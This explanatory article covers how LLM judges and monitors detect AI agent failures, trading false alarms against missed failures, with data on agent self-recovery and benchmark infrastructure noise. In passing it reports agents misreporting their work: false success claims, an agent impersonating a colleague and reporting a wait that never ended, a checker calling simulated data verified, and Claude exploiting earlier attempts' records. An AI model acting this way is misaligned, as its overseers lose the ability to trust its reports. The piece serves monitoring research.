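# Telling passing errors from real failures in AI agents, and how LLM judges trade false alarms against missed failures

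## What counts as an agent failure, and the two ways a detector can be wrong

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, such as a click or a database query, receives the result, and repeats this until it stops. People use agents to write software, answer customers and operate websites. A run (many papers say "trajectory") is the full record of one attempt at a task, with the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in order. Long runs commonly contain errors. Some disappear within a few steps, some come from a website or tool rather than the agent, and some cause the task to fail even though the agent reports success.

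A failure detector is any method that examines an agent's run, during or after it, and flags the run if it seems to be failing. Many detectors are LLM judges, which are language models that read all or part of a run and give a verdict. Others are state checks, programs that ignore the transcript and inspect what the agent left behind, such as changes to a database. Engineers disagree about how far to trust a flag. Some prefer to wait before acting on one, because agents often repair their own errors. Others worry more about failures that are never flagged, because judges often pass failed runs. Both positions depend on what counts as a failure, and on whether one is counting false alarms or missed failures.

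### Errors and failures

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with the sample goal of getting the cheapest flight from Seattle to Boston on June 3rd. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* has a similar example. Suppose the agent fills in the form on an airline's site, compares fares, pays, and ends with a message confirming the booking. That message is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A state check queries the database, while an LLM judge may have only the message to go on. If there is no reservation, the run is a false success, which *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies: the agent reports that the task is done, but the environment shows otherwise.

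*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people often conflate in ordinary speech. A failure occurs when a system delivers incorrect service. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of the error. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the system either never uses the wrong part of its state or overwrites it in time.

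*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to agents and gives a case close to the booking example. At step 3 of a flight search, an agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and recovered at step 8 by reopening the airline's site and resuming the search.

An error can also persist while seeming minor at each step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, so the run ended with the task unfinished.

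Whether a run has failed depends on what the task required. Wang and colleagues specify a task in four parts: a goal condition, rules that must always hold, a set of authorised actions, and a budget. A run completes the task if the final state meets the goal condition, but it is policy-compliant only if the agent also kept to the rules and the authorised actions throughout. A malformed tool call that the agent later corrects is therefore a recovered error, while disclosing data without authorisation is a failure whatever the final answer. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they assume that users do not forgive unrequested purchases, so an agent that books the right seat but adds insurance nobody requested would probably fail too.

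People will still disagree about some cases. Avižienis and colleagues conceded that failures can be "subjective and disputable". For example, Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem in a customer-service benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The grader followed the benchmark's rules and failed the run, although the user got a better result. A run fails only by some standard, so if a detector applies a different standard from the benchmark's, the disagreement will appear in the statistics as a detector error.

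### Trouble that passes

Even when a run ends well, a detector can flag it because the agent made an error and fixed it, because something in the environment broke and then worked again, or because the detector's own score briefly jumped.

Self-recovery, as Duan and colleagues define it, means that the agent corrects a local error in its own later steps, without outside help. An agent can therefore recover from one error, such as by getting "SEA" into the right field, and still book the wrong day. It may also recover without showing that it identified the error. In one of their illustrations, an agent keeps switching between two product pages although it already knows which product fits the budget, and then selects the right one. Someone labelling a finished run can check the later steps to see whether the agent recovered. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), an LLM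 judge scans a completed failed run, marks candidate errors, and records whether later steps corrected each one. A detector that works while the agent is running does not have those later steps, so it has to predict whether the agent will recover.

Faults in the environment need not be the agent's doing. Rosset and colleagues list login walls, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep bots out), closed businesses and sold-out dates as factors outside the agent's control. Only some environment faults are temporary. A page that timed out may load on the second attempt, but a full flight stays full, and the user has no ticket, whoever is at fault. The classical test is to try again. Avižienis and colleagues note that if the error comes back, the fault is not intermittent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports the same for agents, where retrying a broken tool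 returned the same broken result.

Many detectors compute a score after every step and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold, but a momentary spike may occur in a run that has nothing wrong with it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that raises its alarm at the first step where a safety score falls below a fixed value, even if the score returns to normal at the next step. The risk of a false alarm therefore grows with the number of steps. If each of n steps in a good run has probability p of setting off a false alarm, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that, when p is 5%, the risk is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Steps in a real run are seldom independent, and without that assumption the figure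 for ten steps could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. An operator therefore can't work out how often runs will set off false alarms from the rate per step alone.

### Four outcomes, four measures

Set against what really happened, a verdict on a run has one of four outcomes.

| | The run failed | The run succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True alarm | False alarm |
| Detector does not flag it | Missed failure | Correct silence |

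Recall is the share of failed runs that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that it flags. Each is calculated from one column of the table. Precision, calculated from the top row, is the share of flagged runs that really failed.

Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. One judge read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, so it could not notice four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. Its recall on those four types still ranged from 34% to 76%, but it flagged the original, fault-free runs just as often.

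The fourth measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), applies to detectors that give a score instead of a verdict. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a riskier score than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all such pairs, it does not describe performance at any particular threshold. Gao tested a monitor that reads a model's internal activations to predict whether an agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold that Gao had set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of 38 cases containing an unsafe attempt. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the 5% limit applied to groups of ten. However, a few harmless attempts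 with very high scores can produce such a gap in any detector, because they barely lower the AUROC but push a strict threshold above the scores of most real failures.

The table also doesn't specify whether a flag refers to a single error or to the whole run. Suppose a detector correctly spots an error in the flight search at step 4, with "SEA" in the address bar. If the agent then recovers and books the seat, the flag is a false alarm about the run. It is also a false alarm about the error if the detector is meant to flag only errors that will persist, as in the prediction task Duan and colleagues set up. If the agent instead recovers from the typing error but later pays for the wrong date, the flag is still a false alarm about the error under that task, but a count by runs treats it as a true alarm. From here on, "false alarm" means a flag on a run that succeeds, and figures that count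 single errors are labeled as such.

### Which class is positive

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on which class is called positive. For a failure detector, the positive class is failure, so a false negative is a missed failure. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a study of a food-ordering agent, uses the term this way. Many papers on judges instead treat success as the positive class. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) does so because one use of a judge is to select good runs for training. In that paper, a false positive is a failed run that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a valid run that it rejects.

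Rosset and colleagues report a false-positive rate of at least 45% for an older judge called WebVoyager, meaning that it passed at least 45% of failed runs. A reader who missed the reversal and took "false positive" to mean a false alarm would conclude that the judge was too strict, when it was too lenient.

From here on positive means "flagged as a failure", and figures from papers with the opposite convention appear in converted form. The conversion is short:

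- Recall of failures = 1 − the false-positive rate in the success convention.
- False-alarm rate = 1 − recall in the success convention.
- AUROC stays the same, provided that the direction of the score is reversed too.

In *VeriCUA* (2026), a judge that reads screenshots of phone apps has a recall of 69.7% and a false-positive rate of 15.4%, with success as the positive class. Subtracting these rates from 100% shows that the judge flags 30.3% of the successful runs and 84.6% of the failed ones. Precision can't be converted this way. With success as the positive class, precision is the share of passed runs that succeeded. Calculating the share of flagged runs that failed also requires the underlying counts or the share of all runs that fail.

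### Why the share of failures matters

That share is the base rate, and it affects an operator's experience more than people tend to expect. For example, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate might check 1,000 runs.

| | 100 runs fail | 500 runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 80 | 400 |
| Missed failures | 20 | 100 |
| False alarms | 90 | 50 |
| Precision | 47% | 89% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but when there are few failures, there are 900 good runs it could wrongly flag, and more than half of its alarms are wrong.

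Test sets usually contain a much higher share of failures than real traffic does, so a detector's precision on a test set can overstate its precision in use. In Mohammadi's test set, 300 of 400 runs were faulty. The judge that read only the reply had an overall recall of 61% and a false-alarm rate of 33%, and about 85% of its flags were correct. Mohammadi calculates that its precision would be 9% if only 5% of runs were faulty. Another judge, which checked every step, raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but 100 runs cannot rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, and again with 5% of runs faulty, its precision would be 55%.

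Better agents fail less often, so a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. In *PIVOT* (2026), the precision of a critic that flags faulty travel plans fell from 0.99 to 0.49 as the underlying model grew stronger. The lower failure rate probably explains much of the drop, although a stronger model's mistakes may also be harder to recognise.

### Moving the threshold

Setting the threshold of a scoring detector trades missed failures against false alarms. A more sensitive threshold catches more failures but also wrongly flags more good runs. Reducing both errors at once requires a score that better separates failures from good runs.

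Suppose a more sensitive setting raises the recall of the detector above from 80% to 95% and its false alarm rate from 10% to 30%. If 100 of 1,000 runs are failures, the change prevents 15 missed failures and adds 180 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed failure does more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 500 are failures, it prevents 75 missed failures and adds 100 false alarms, and the ratio needs to exceed only about 1.33. The best threshold therefore depends on the base rate of failures as well as the harm each kind of error does.

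This rule becomes a simple threshold when the detector's score is a trustworthy probability, meaning, for example, that about a fifth of the runs scored 20% do fail. If a missed failure causes a loss of M and a false alarm causes a loss of F, flagging a run with failure probability p is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, that is, when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the loss from a miss is 12 times the loss from a false alarm, the threshold is 1 in 13, or about 8%. If the losses are equal, it is 50%.

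The harm from each kind of error depends on how the detector is used. In live monitoring, as Schirmer and colleagues point out, a false alarm interrupts a system that was working, and a missed failure gives its operators a false sense of security. When a judge filters runs for training, Lù and colleagues worry most about failed runs that the judge accepts, because the next agent learns from them. Discarding a good run only reduces efficiency somewhat. Often nobody can quantify the harm from either mistake. An operator can then set the false-alarm rate that users or reviewers will tolerate and look for the threshold that catches the most failures within that limit. Gao frames the problem this way.

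## The case for waiting: many errors are repaired by the agent itself

An operator could set a detector to flag every run at its first error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs in which coding agents worked through a command line, using labels that a language model drafted and human annotators checked. Of the 610 successful runs, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Under this policy, even a detector that recognised errors perfectly would have raised a false alarm on each of those runs. If one run in ten failed, about one alarm in seven would be correct.

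Errors are normal in runs that succeed, so a first error is weak evidence that a run will fail. Intervening at that point may also be unnecessary or harmful. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that sends corrective advice to coding agents while they work. When the advice came late, some agents had already recovered without it. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same corrective step can rescue one run and derail another that would have succeeded. Whether it is better to wait depends on how often agents repair their own errors, how long they take, and whether anyone can predict which errors they will repair.

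### How often agents recover, and how fast

The most detailed count comes from ReInBench (Duan and colleagues, October 2026), a dataset of 1,259 runs and 1,403 errors. The runs are existing records from two benchmarks. One supplied 986 runs in which agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 did desktop tasks, such as editing spreadsheets or moving data between applications. The other supplied 273 runs in which an agent built on GPT-5 worked on live websites.

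For each error, they recorded up to three moments. Onset is the step at which the error first occurs. Recognition is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or visibly starts to correct it. Recovery is the first step at which the screen or the tool's response meets a criterion written for that particular error, such as the right text being in the right field. In the flight search where the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar, it took two steps to notice the problem and three more to correct it. Failed attempts to fix an error before recovery count as part of the same error, but repeating the mistake after recovery counts as a new one.

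Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled every run independently. Three researchers then checked each label against the record. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole run and settled the labels together. They could see the models' labels and explanations while checking, which may have made them more likely to agree with the models.

Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors, or 52%. The rate was 54.8% on desktop tasks (659 of 1,202) and 32.8% on web tasks (66 of 201). The web runs used a different model and a different agent program, so this gap doesn't show that recovery is harder on websites. The web runs also lacked screenshots, so some repairs may have been impossible to verify.

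Most recoveries were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Agents that showed any sign of recognising an error usually did so about one step after it began, and on desktop tasks they completed 73.3% of these recoveries within two more steps. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent never visibly recognised the error and carried on until the problem was gone. A few recoveries took far longer, up to 78 steps on desktop tasks and 48 on web tasks, so no reasonable waiting period would cover every error that an agent eventually fixes.

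Even a short wait makes an alarm more reliable. Agents leave about 45 of every 100 desktop errors unrepaired, so an alarm raised at the onset of every error would be correct about 45% of the time. Agents repair at least half of the other 55 within two steps, so an alarm raised only for errors that remain after two steps would be correct about 62% of the time. On web tasks, a three-step wait would raise the figure from 67% to about 80%. These estimates count each error separately and assume that the detector can identify repairs, which is easier for a wrongly filled field than for a wrong belief.

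Repairs take somewhat longer in command-line work. Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of five steps and failed ones took 12. They suggest that an agent should stop and reconsider its diagnosis when a repair runs well past the usual length. An operator could also use an unusually long repair to trigger an alarm.

The recovery rate also depends on the model. On ReInBench's desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The order was the same on tasks where all three made errors (43.8%, 52.7% and 64.4%), so easier tasks don't explain the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also made only about one error per run, compared with almost two for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models had a median recovery time of two steps. Of the tasks on which at least one model repaired all its errors, all three did so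 on just 7.8%, so one model's recovery on a task is a poor guide to whether another will recover.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, measured a lower recovery rate with a weaker model. Their monitor, also called Sentry, reads an agent's recent steps and flags loops, stalls and claims that the agent's observations do not support. At 200 flagged points, they copied the state of the run and let one copy continue without help. The agent, in most cases the small model Qwen3.5-9B, recovered within ten steps in 67 cases (33.5%). The exact figure is uncertain because a language model judged the recoveries, and it agreed with human annotators on about 82% of such judgments. Still, the result suggests that waiting is less reliable when the model is small or when the detector flags only behaviour that already looks stuck.

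### Which errors agents repair

Agents recover from some kinds of error far more often than from others. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) reports on about 4,000 errors from 1,805 runs by eight models on the company's own coding benchmark.

| Type of error | Share repaired |
|---|---|
| File not marked as executable | 96% |
| Unknown option or subcommand | 95% |
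| All command-line errors | 85% |
| Program crash | 41% |
| Connection refused or server unreachable | 39% |
| All network errors | 35% |
| Failure to look up a server's address (DNS) | 16% |

These are the company's own figures. A language model extracted the labels, and the rates for crashes, refused connections and address lookups are each based on fewer than 40 cases. Still, the pattern is plausible. A mistyped command usually produces an error message that identifies the problem, the standard fix is well known, and the failed command has changed nothing, so the agent can try again. If a server is down, the agent can read the error message but may be unable to fix the cause.

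It therefore makes sense to wait a few steps after a command-line error, the most common kind in Snorkel's data at 37% of the total. After a failed address lookup, one or two retries would be enough to show whether the fault was temporary.

Snorkel AI also compared passed and failed runs. They had similar numbers of errors, 2.09 and 2.71 per run, but agents repaired 95.0% of the errors in passed runs and 73.5% in failed ones. The company presents this as evidence that recovery separates success from failure. But agents still repaired most of the errors in failed runs, so seeing an agent fix a mistake, or even several, is not a good reason to stop watching the run.

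### Predicting a repair before it happens

An operator would not have to wait if a program could predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would repair it. Duan and colleagues built a program, ReCoF, to make this prediction. It receives only the task goal and up to five steps of the run, ending with the step where the error occurs. These steps include the agent's reasoning, its actions, the responses and any screenshots.

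The prediction has three parts. First, existing neural networks turn the text and screenshots into lists of numbers, which a set of classifiers convert into scores. Duan and colleagues trained these classifiers, which they call experts, on past errors with known outcomes, so each expert's score reflects how often agents failed to recover from similar-looking situations. Some experts use only text, some only images and some both, and most are specific to one agent model. Second, an assessing LLM, GLM-5.3-Flash, reads the same five steps and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent will recover. Third, a fusion step combines the scores and the verdict.

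The fusion step is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Its inputs are the score pⱼ from each expert j, where higher values mean a repair is less likely; the LLM's verdict a, which is 1 if it predicts no repair and 0 if it predicts one; the identity of the agent's model; and the products pⱼ(2a − 1). The products let ReCoF learn to weight an expert's score differently depending on the LLM's verdict. Since 2a − 1 is either +1 or −1, if wⱼ is the weight on the score and vⱼ the weight on its product, the score's total weight is wⱼ + vⱼ when the LLM predicts no repair and wⱼ − vⱼ when it predicts one. ReCoF flags the error if the resulting probability exceeds a threshold, which Duan and colleagues set separately for each agent model.

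They tested ReCoF on 238 desktop errors from tasks it had not seen in training. They compared it with asking the assessing LLM directly and with four existing monitors that they adapted to the same question: Sentry, Wink, and two failure predictors, AgentForesight and PrefixGuard. An error counts as positive if the agent never repairs it. Each cell gives precision, then recall, in per cent.

| Method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
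|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoF | 70 / 75 | 72 / 64 | 71 / 59 |
| LLM asked directly | 70 / 57 | 72 / 57 | 50 / 44 |
| AgentForesight | 78 / 34 | 77 / 43 | 40 / 11 |
| Sentry | 69 / 38 | 72 / 57 | 43 / 17 |
| Wink | 66 / 55 | 67 / 43 | 20 / 17 |
| PrefixGuard | 53 / 68 | 41 / 16 | 43 / 50 |

ReCoF had the highest recall for all three models, and its precision was about equal to or better than that of asking the LLM directly. It still missed between a quarter and two fifths of the errors that agents never repaired.

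The accuracy figures from Duan and colleagues can also be used to calculate how often each method raised a false alarm by flagging an error that the agent went on to fix. ReCoF flagged 27% of these errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14% for Kimi K2.5. Asking the LLM directly flagged 19%, 13% and 22%. For the two Claude models, ReCoF caught more unrepaired errors but also raised more false alarms, which a more sensitive threshold could have done without any better prediction. ReCoF reduced both missed failures and false alarms only for Kimi K2.5, and that part of the test contained just 18 unrepaired errors.

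ReCoF is also given the step at which the error occurred, which a live monitor would not know. In practice, another detector would have to find the error first, and its delays and mistakes would add to ReCoF's own. The experiment shows that five steps of context contain some information about whether an agent will recover, but it does not yet give operators a way to avoid waiting.

### Repairing errors and finishing the task

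The case for waiting depends on the assumption that a repaired error no longer matters. Duan and colleagues checked this by comparing error recovery with task completion in the 727 runs that contained at least one error. The agent completed the task in 60.0% of runs where it repaired all its errors, 18.0% where it repaired only some, and 20.6% where it repaired none.

The difference between 60.0% and the other two figures is large, but the repairs may not have caused the successes, because an easy task makes it easier both to fix a mistake and to finish. Partial repair requires at least two errors, whereas the other two groups include runs with only one. Runs with partial repair are therefore probably harder and messier, so their low figure is not evidence that fixing one error out of two is useless.

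Even a perfect version of ReCoF, one that flagged every error the agent would leave unrepaired and no others, would misjudge some runs. It would flag none of the runs in which the agent repaired everything, although 40% of them failed. It would also flag the runs in which the agent repaired nothing, and about a fifth of those succeeded. An unrepaired error is much better evidence of failure than a first error, but the final result would still need to be judged.

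ReInBench's recovery rates have two further limits. An error counts as unrepaired if the run ends first, so the rates may understate how often agents would recover if given more steps, although the operator is still left with an unrepaired error when the run ends. The dataset also contains only four models, all older than the leading models of late 2026. The improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some reason to expect that newer models recover more often, but this compares only two models from one company.

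### Errors that the agent does not notice

A more serious problem with waiting is that some errors produce no sign that anything is wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent asked to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent treated the lack of output as success and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It discovered the problem only at step 23, when the version-control program reported no repository there.

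They looked for the same sequence in all 1,184 failed runs. In each run, they marked the decisive error, which determined the failure, and the point after which the agent made no successful attempt to correct it. The median gap between the two was one step. The decisive error typically came at about step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. By then, most of these agents were well past the point at which they might have recovered unaided.

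In these runs, an operator who spotted every decisive error immediately could have acted before the point of no return in 60.9% of cases. Waiting two steps would have reduced that share to 43.9%. The loss is real but moderate, and it may overstate the harm of waiting, because Zhao and colleagues defined the point of no return by what the agent did without help. Errors that nobody could see caused a much greater delay.

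Agents may ignore evidence of an error even when they have it. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues published an analysis of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions and programming. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure became apparent, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence available and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these 19, an agent responsible for checking the results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

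Noticing a problem did not lead to a repair either. The agents responded in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty belief or data, and only four removed part of it. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so they returned to the same loop.

These numbers can't be compared directly with ReInBench's 52%, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs. Successful recoveries are largely missing from such runs by design, so the data give no repair rate. A language model also did all the annotation, with no human check of the labels beyond a comparison with existing ones. The study still casts doubt on the idea that an agent will correct itself once it has the evidence. Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast in coding runs. Visible error signals were about equally common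 in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in time in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. If an agent has seen a clear contradiction and carried on as before, an operator has little reason to keep waiting.

### Recovery from silent errors in newer models

Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested recovery from silent errors directly in *SecondChance*, and included a newer model. They collected 129 errors that agents had made while changing data, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. In each case, the tool had reported success. They restored the exact situation after each error and let up to 12 models continue from there.

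The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, attempted 75 of the errors. Without help, it corrected 21% and fully recovered from 16%. A full recovery required finishing the task and telling the user, if there was one, about the error. All the models together corrected only 2%. Telling GPT-6.1-sol that an earlier action had been wrong did not change how many errors it corrected. Pointing out which action was wrong raised the share it corrected to 27%, and giving it a repair plan raised it to 43%.

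Several features of the test lower these rates. Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix and could not establish a fix for another 57. Most of the models also had to continue a different model's work, and might have kept better track of their own. But the result is similar without the impossible cases. Two of the three benchmarks together had 37 errors with a known fix, and nine of the 12 models corrected none of them without a repair plan.

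In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) steered desktop agents off course in the middle of tasks that the same agents had previously completed. They then checked whether the agents returned to the earlier state closely enough for the rest of the original actions to work. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 seldom did so on their own, and the best open model did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to restore the earlier state raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, so the agents had some ability that they were not using. This standard is much stricter than ReInBench's, which also accepts a valid detour, so agents that rarely meet it could still recover often by ReInBench's standard. But the low rates suggest that agents rarely undo the side effects of a mistake unless someone asks them to.

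Such side effects can go unnoticed when an agent finishes its task. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone and web applications, Dokme and colleagues found that 40 of the 84 runs that passed the benchmark's own check still contained the original error, in some cases a duplicate payment. An operator who waited for the result of that check would have missed these errors.

The evidence therefore supports waiting a few steps when an error is visible, the agent is responding to it, and the failed action has changed nothing. It supports waiting much less after an action that silently changed someone's data. Some of those changes can't be undone even if a monitor raises an alarm immediately. In 30 runs that Dokme and colleagues examined state by state, 14 errors were still fixable at the end, but nine became impossible to fix at the step where the agent made them. To prevent those nine, a monitor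 would have had to check the action before the agent carried it out.

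## The case for excusing the environment: failures the agent did not cause

Some runs fail because of problems the agent did not cause and cannot fix. The host machine may shut down a coding agent's container (the sealed-off environment in which it works) because memory use jumped for a moment. A model provider may refuse requests that arrive too fast (a rate limit). Timeouts, dead websites and login walls can also stop a run. A detector that flags these runs as failures is correct, but the flag becomes a false alarm about the agent if the operator then blames the agent and perhaps replaces or retrains it. Engineers who stress this point want to set such runs aside before judging performance.

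Bug reports suggest there are many such faults. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in agent software, lists 155 in system infrastructure, such as runtime environments and dependencies, compared with 62 in the way agents connect to tools. These counts don't show how many runs each bug spoils, which would take an experiment to measure.

### Infrastructure noise in a coding benchmark

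Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes such an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical tasks that agents do through a command line. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

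The cause was two memory settings for each container: a guaranteed allocation, which the host reserves for it, and a hard limit, above which the host kills it. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends for each task, so the host killed any container that briefly needed slightly more, even if the agent's work was sound. The official leaderboard used a more lenient hosting service that allowed brief excesses.

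Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, agent program and tasks.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's specification (strict) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Within 2 points, no clear change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

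Raising the limit to three times the specification removed almost two thirds of the infrastructure errors but had no clear effect on the score. Anthropic found that most runs that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading toward a correct solution when it ran out of memory. A crash is therefore a reason to distrust a run as a measurement, but poor evidence that the agent would have succeeded without the crash.

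Dropping crashed runs can distort an agent's measured success rate more than counting them as failures, even though dropping them seems fairer to the agent. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs succeed and six crash, and that only one of those six would have succeeded on a sound machine. The agent's true success rate is 51%. Counting the crashes as failures gives 50%, while dropping them gives 50 out of 94, or 53%. Rerunning the crashed runs with more memory would avoid both errors.

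Beyond three times the specification, the pattern changed. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run spared an infrastructure error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that only work with generous resources, such as installing large software packages or running tests that use a lot of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some AI models begin by installing the standard Python data-science libraries. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which need far less memory.

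The crash on that task is hard to blame purely on the environment, since a leaner approach was available. Removing the resource limit would also change what the benchmark measures, because a tight limit favors economical agents and a generous one favors agents that make good use of heavy tools. Anthropic recommends setting the hard limit above the guaranteed allocation, but close enough to it that scores at the two levels are statistically indistinguishable. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that put the hard limit at about three times the specification. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used this method to set the resources for version 4.0. They also gave every task eight hours, and with that change leading models rarely or never ran out of time.

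The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. Anthropic also tested agents on SWE-bench, which asks them to fix reported problems in real software projects. Giving them five times the usual memory raised scores by only 1.54 points, across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless they know the setups matched.

### Filters for environment faults

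Operators can rarely vary the hardware and measure the result, so they usually have to recognise environment faults after they happen. They have four common ways to do this.

The quickest way to find failures the agent did not cause is to sort failed runs by error code. *Handling Errors*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, describes how Inspect can leave runs that end in an error unscored. Inspect can also mark the whole evaluation as failed if, for example, more than 10% of runs end that way. But the code alone may not show the cause. Web services return code 429 for too many requests, which normally means that the caller should wait. Sample code from Trigger.dev, a service for running background jobs, retries after the rate limit resets, but does not retry if the same code comes with a notice that the account has run out of credit.

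Sorting by error code also misclassifies failures in both directions. The filter misses a login wall or a sold-out flight because each appears as an ordinary page with no error code. An agent can also cause a crash, and leaving that run unscored hides a real failure. For evaluations where a crash is a meaningful result, Inspect has an option to score the run on whatever the agent had done before the crash.

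If the fault might be temporary, the operator can retry with growing delays. An overloaded server needs time to recover, and immediate retries only add to its load. UK AISI's *inspect eval-set* has an optional schedule that starts with a 30-second wait and doubles it after each retry, up to a maximum of one hour. The first seven waits add up to just over an hour, so a fault that outlasts them is not temporary for the user's purposes. Operators can also reduce the number of simultaneous connections with each retry, in case their own traffic caused the problem. Retries like these are worth building into the software around the agent, because agents on their own repaired only about a third of network errors in Snorkel AI's data.

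When a run breaks off, the operator can rerun the whole task, but the new run needs a clean start. In its guide to agent evaluations, Anthropic warns that leftover files or exhausted memory can make several runs fail together, so a second failure may have the same cause as the first. Leftover data can also help an agent unfairly. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading the records of earlier attempts in the project's version history.

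Finally, the operator can compare repeated runs. If several unrelated agents stop at the same page, the page is the likely cause. If one agent fails at a different point each time while others finish, the agent probably caused the failures. A failure that disappears on a rerun may still be the agent's fault. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in business software, restores the software to an identical state before every run, so variation between runs comes from the agent. On one task, the same model earned none of the available points in one run and 68% in another. On a second task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

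### How much one run can mislead

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) made the largest measurement of this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models, each in two agent programs and at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, ten times, for 60,000 runs in total.

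The same agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten passes was used. The variation remained even at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model's output repeatable. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still change the calculations slightly.

Tiny differences can decide whether a run succeeds. In two runs at temperature zero, an agent had to change how the Django web framework handles pages of results. Its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole folder, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

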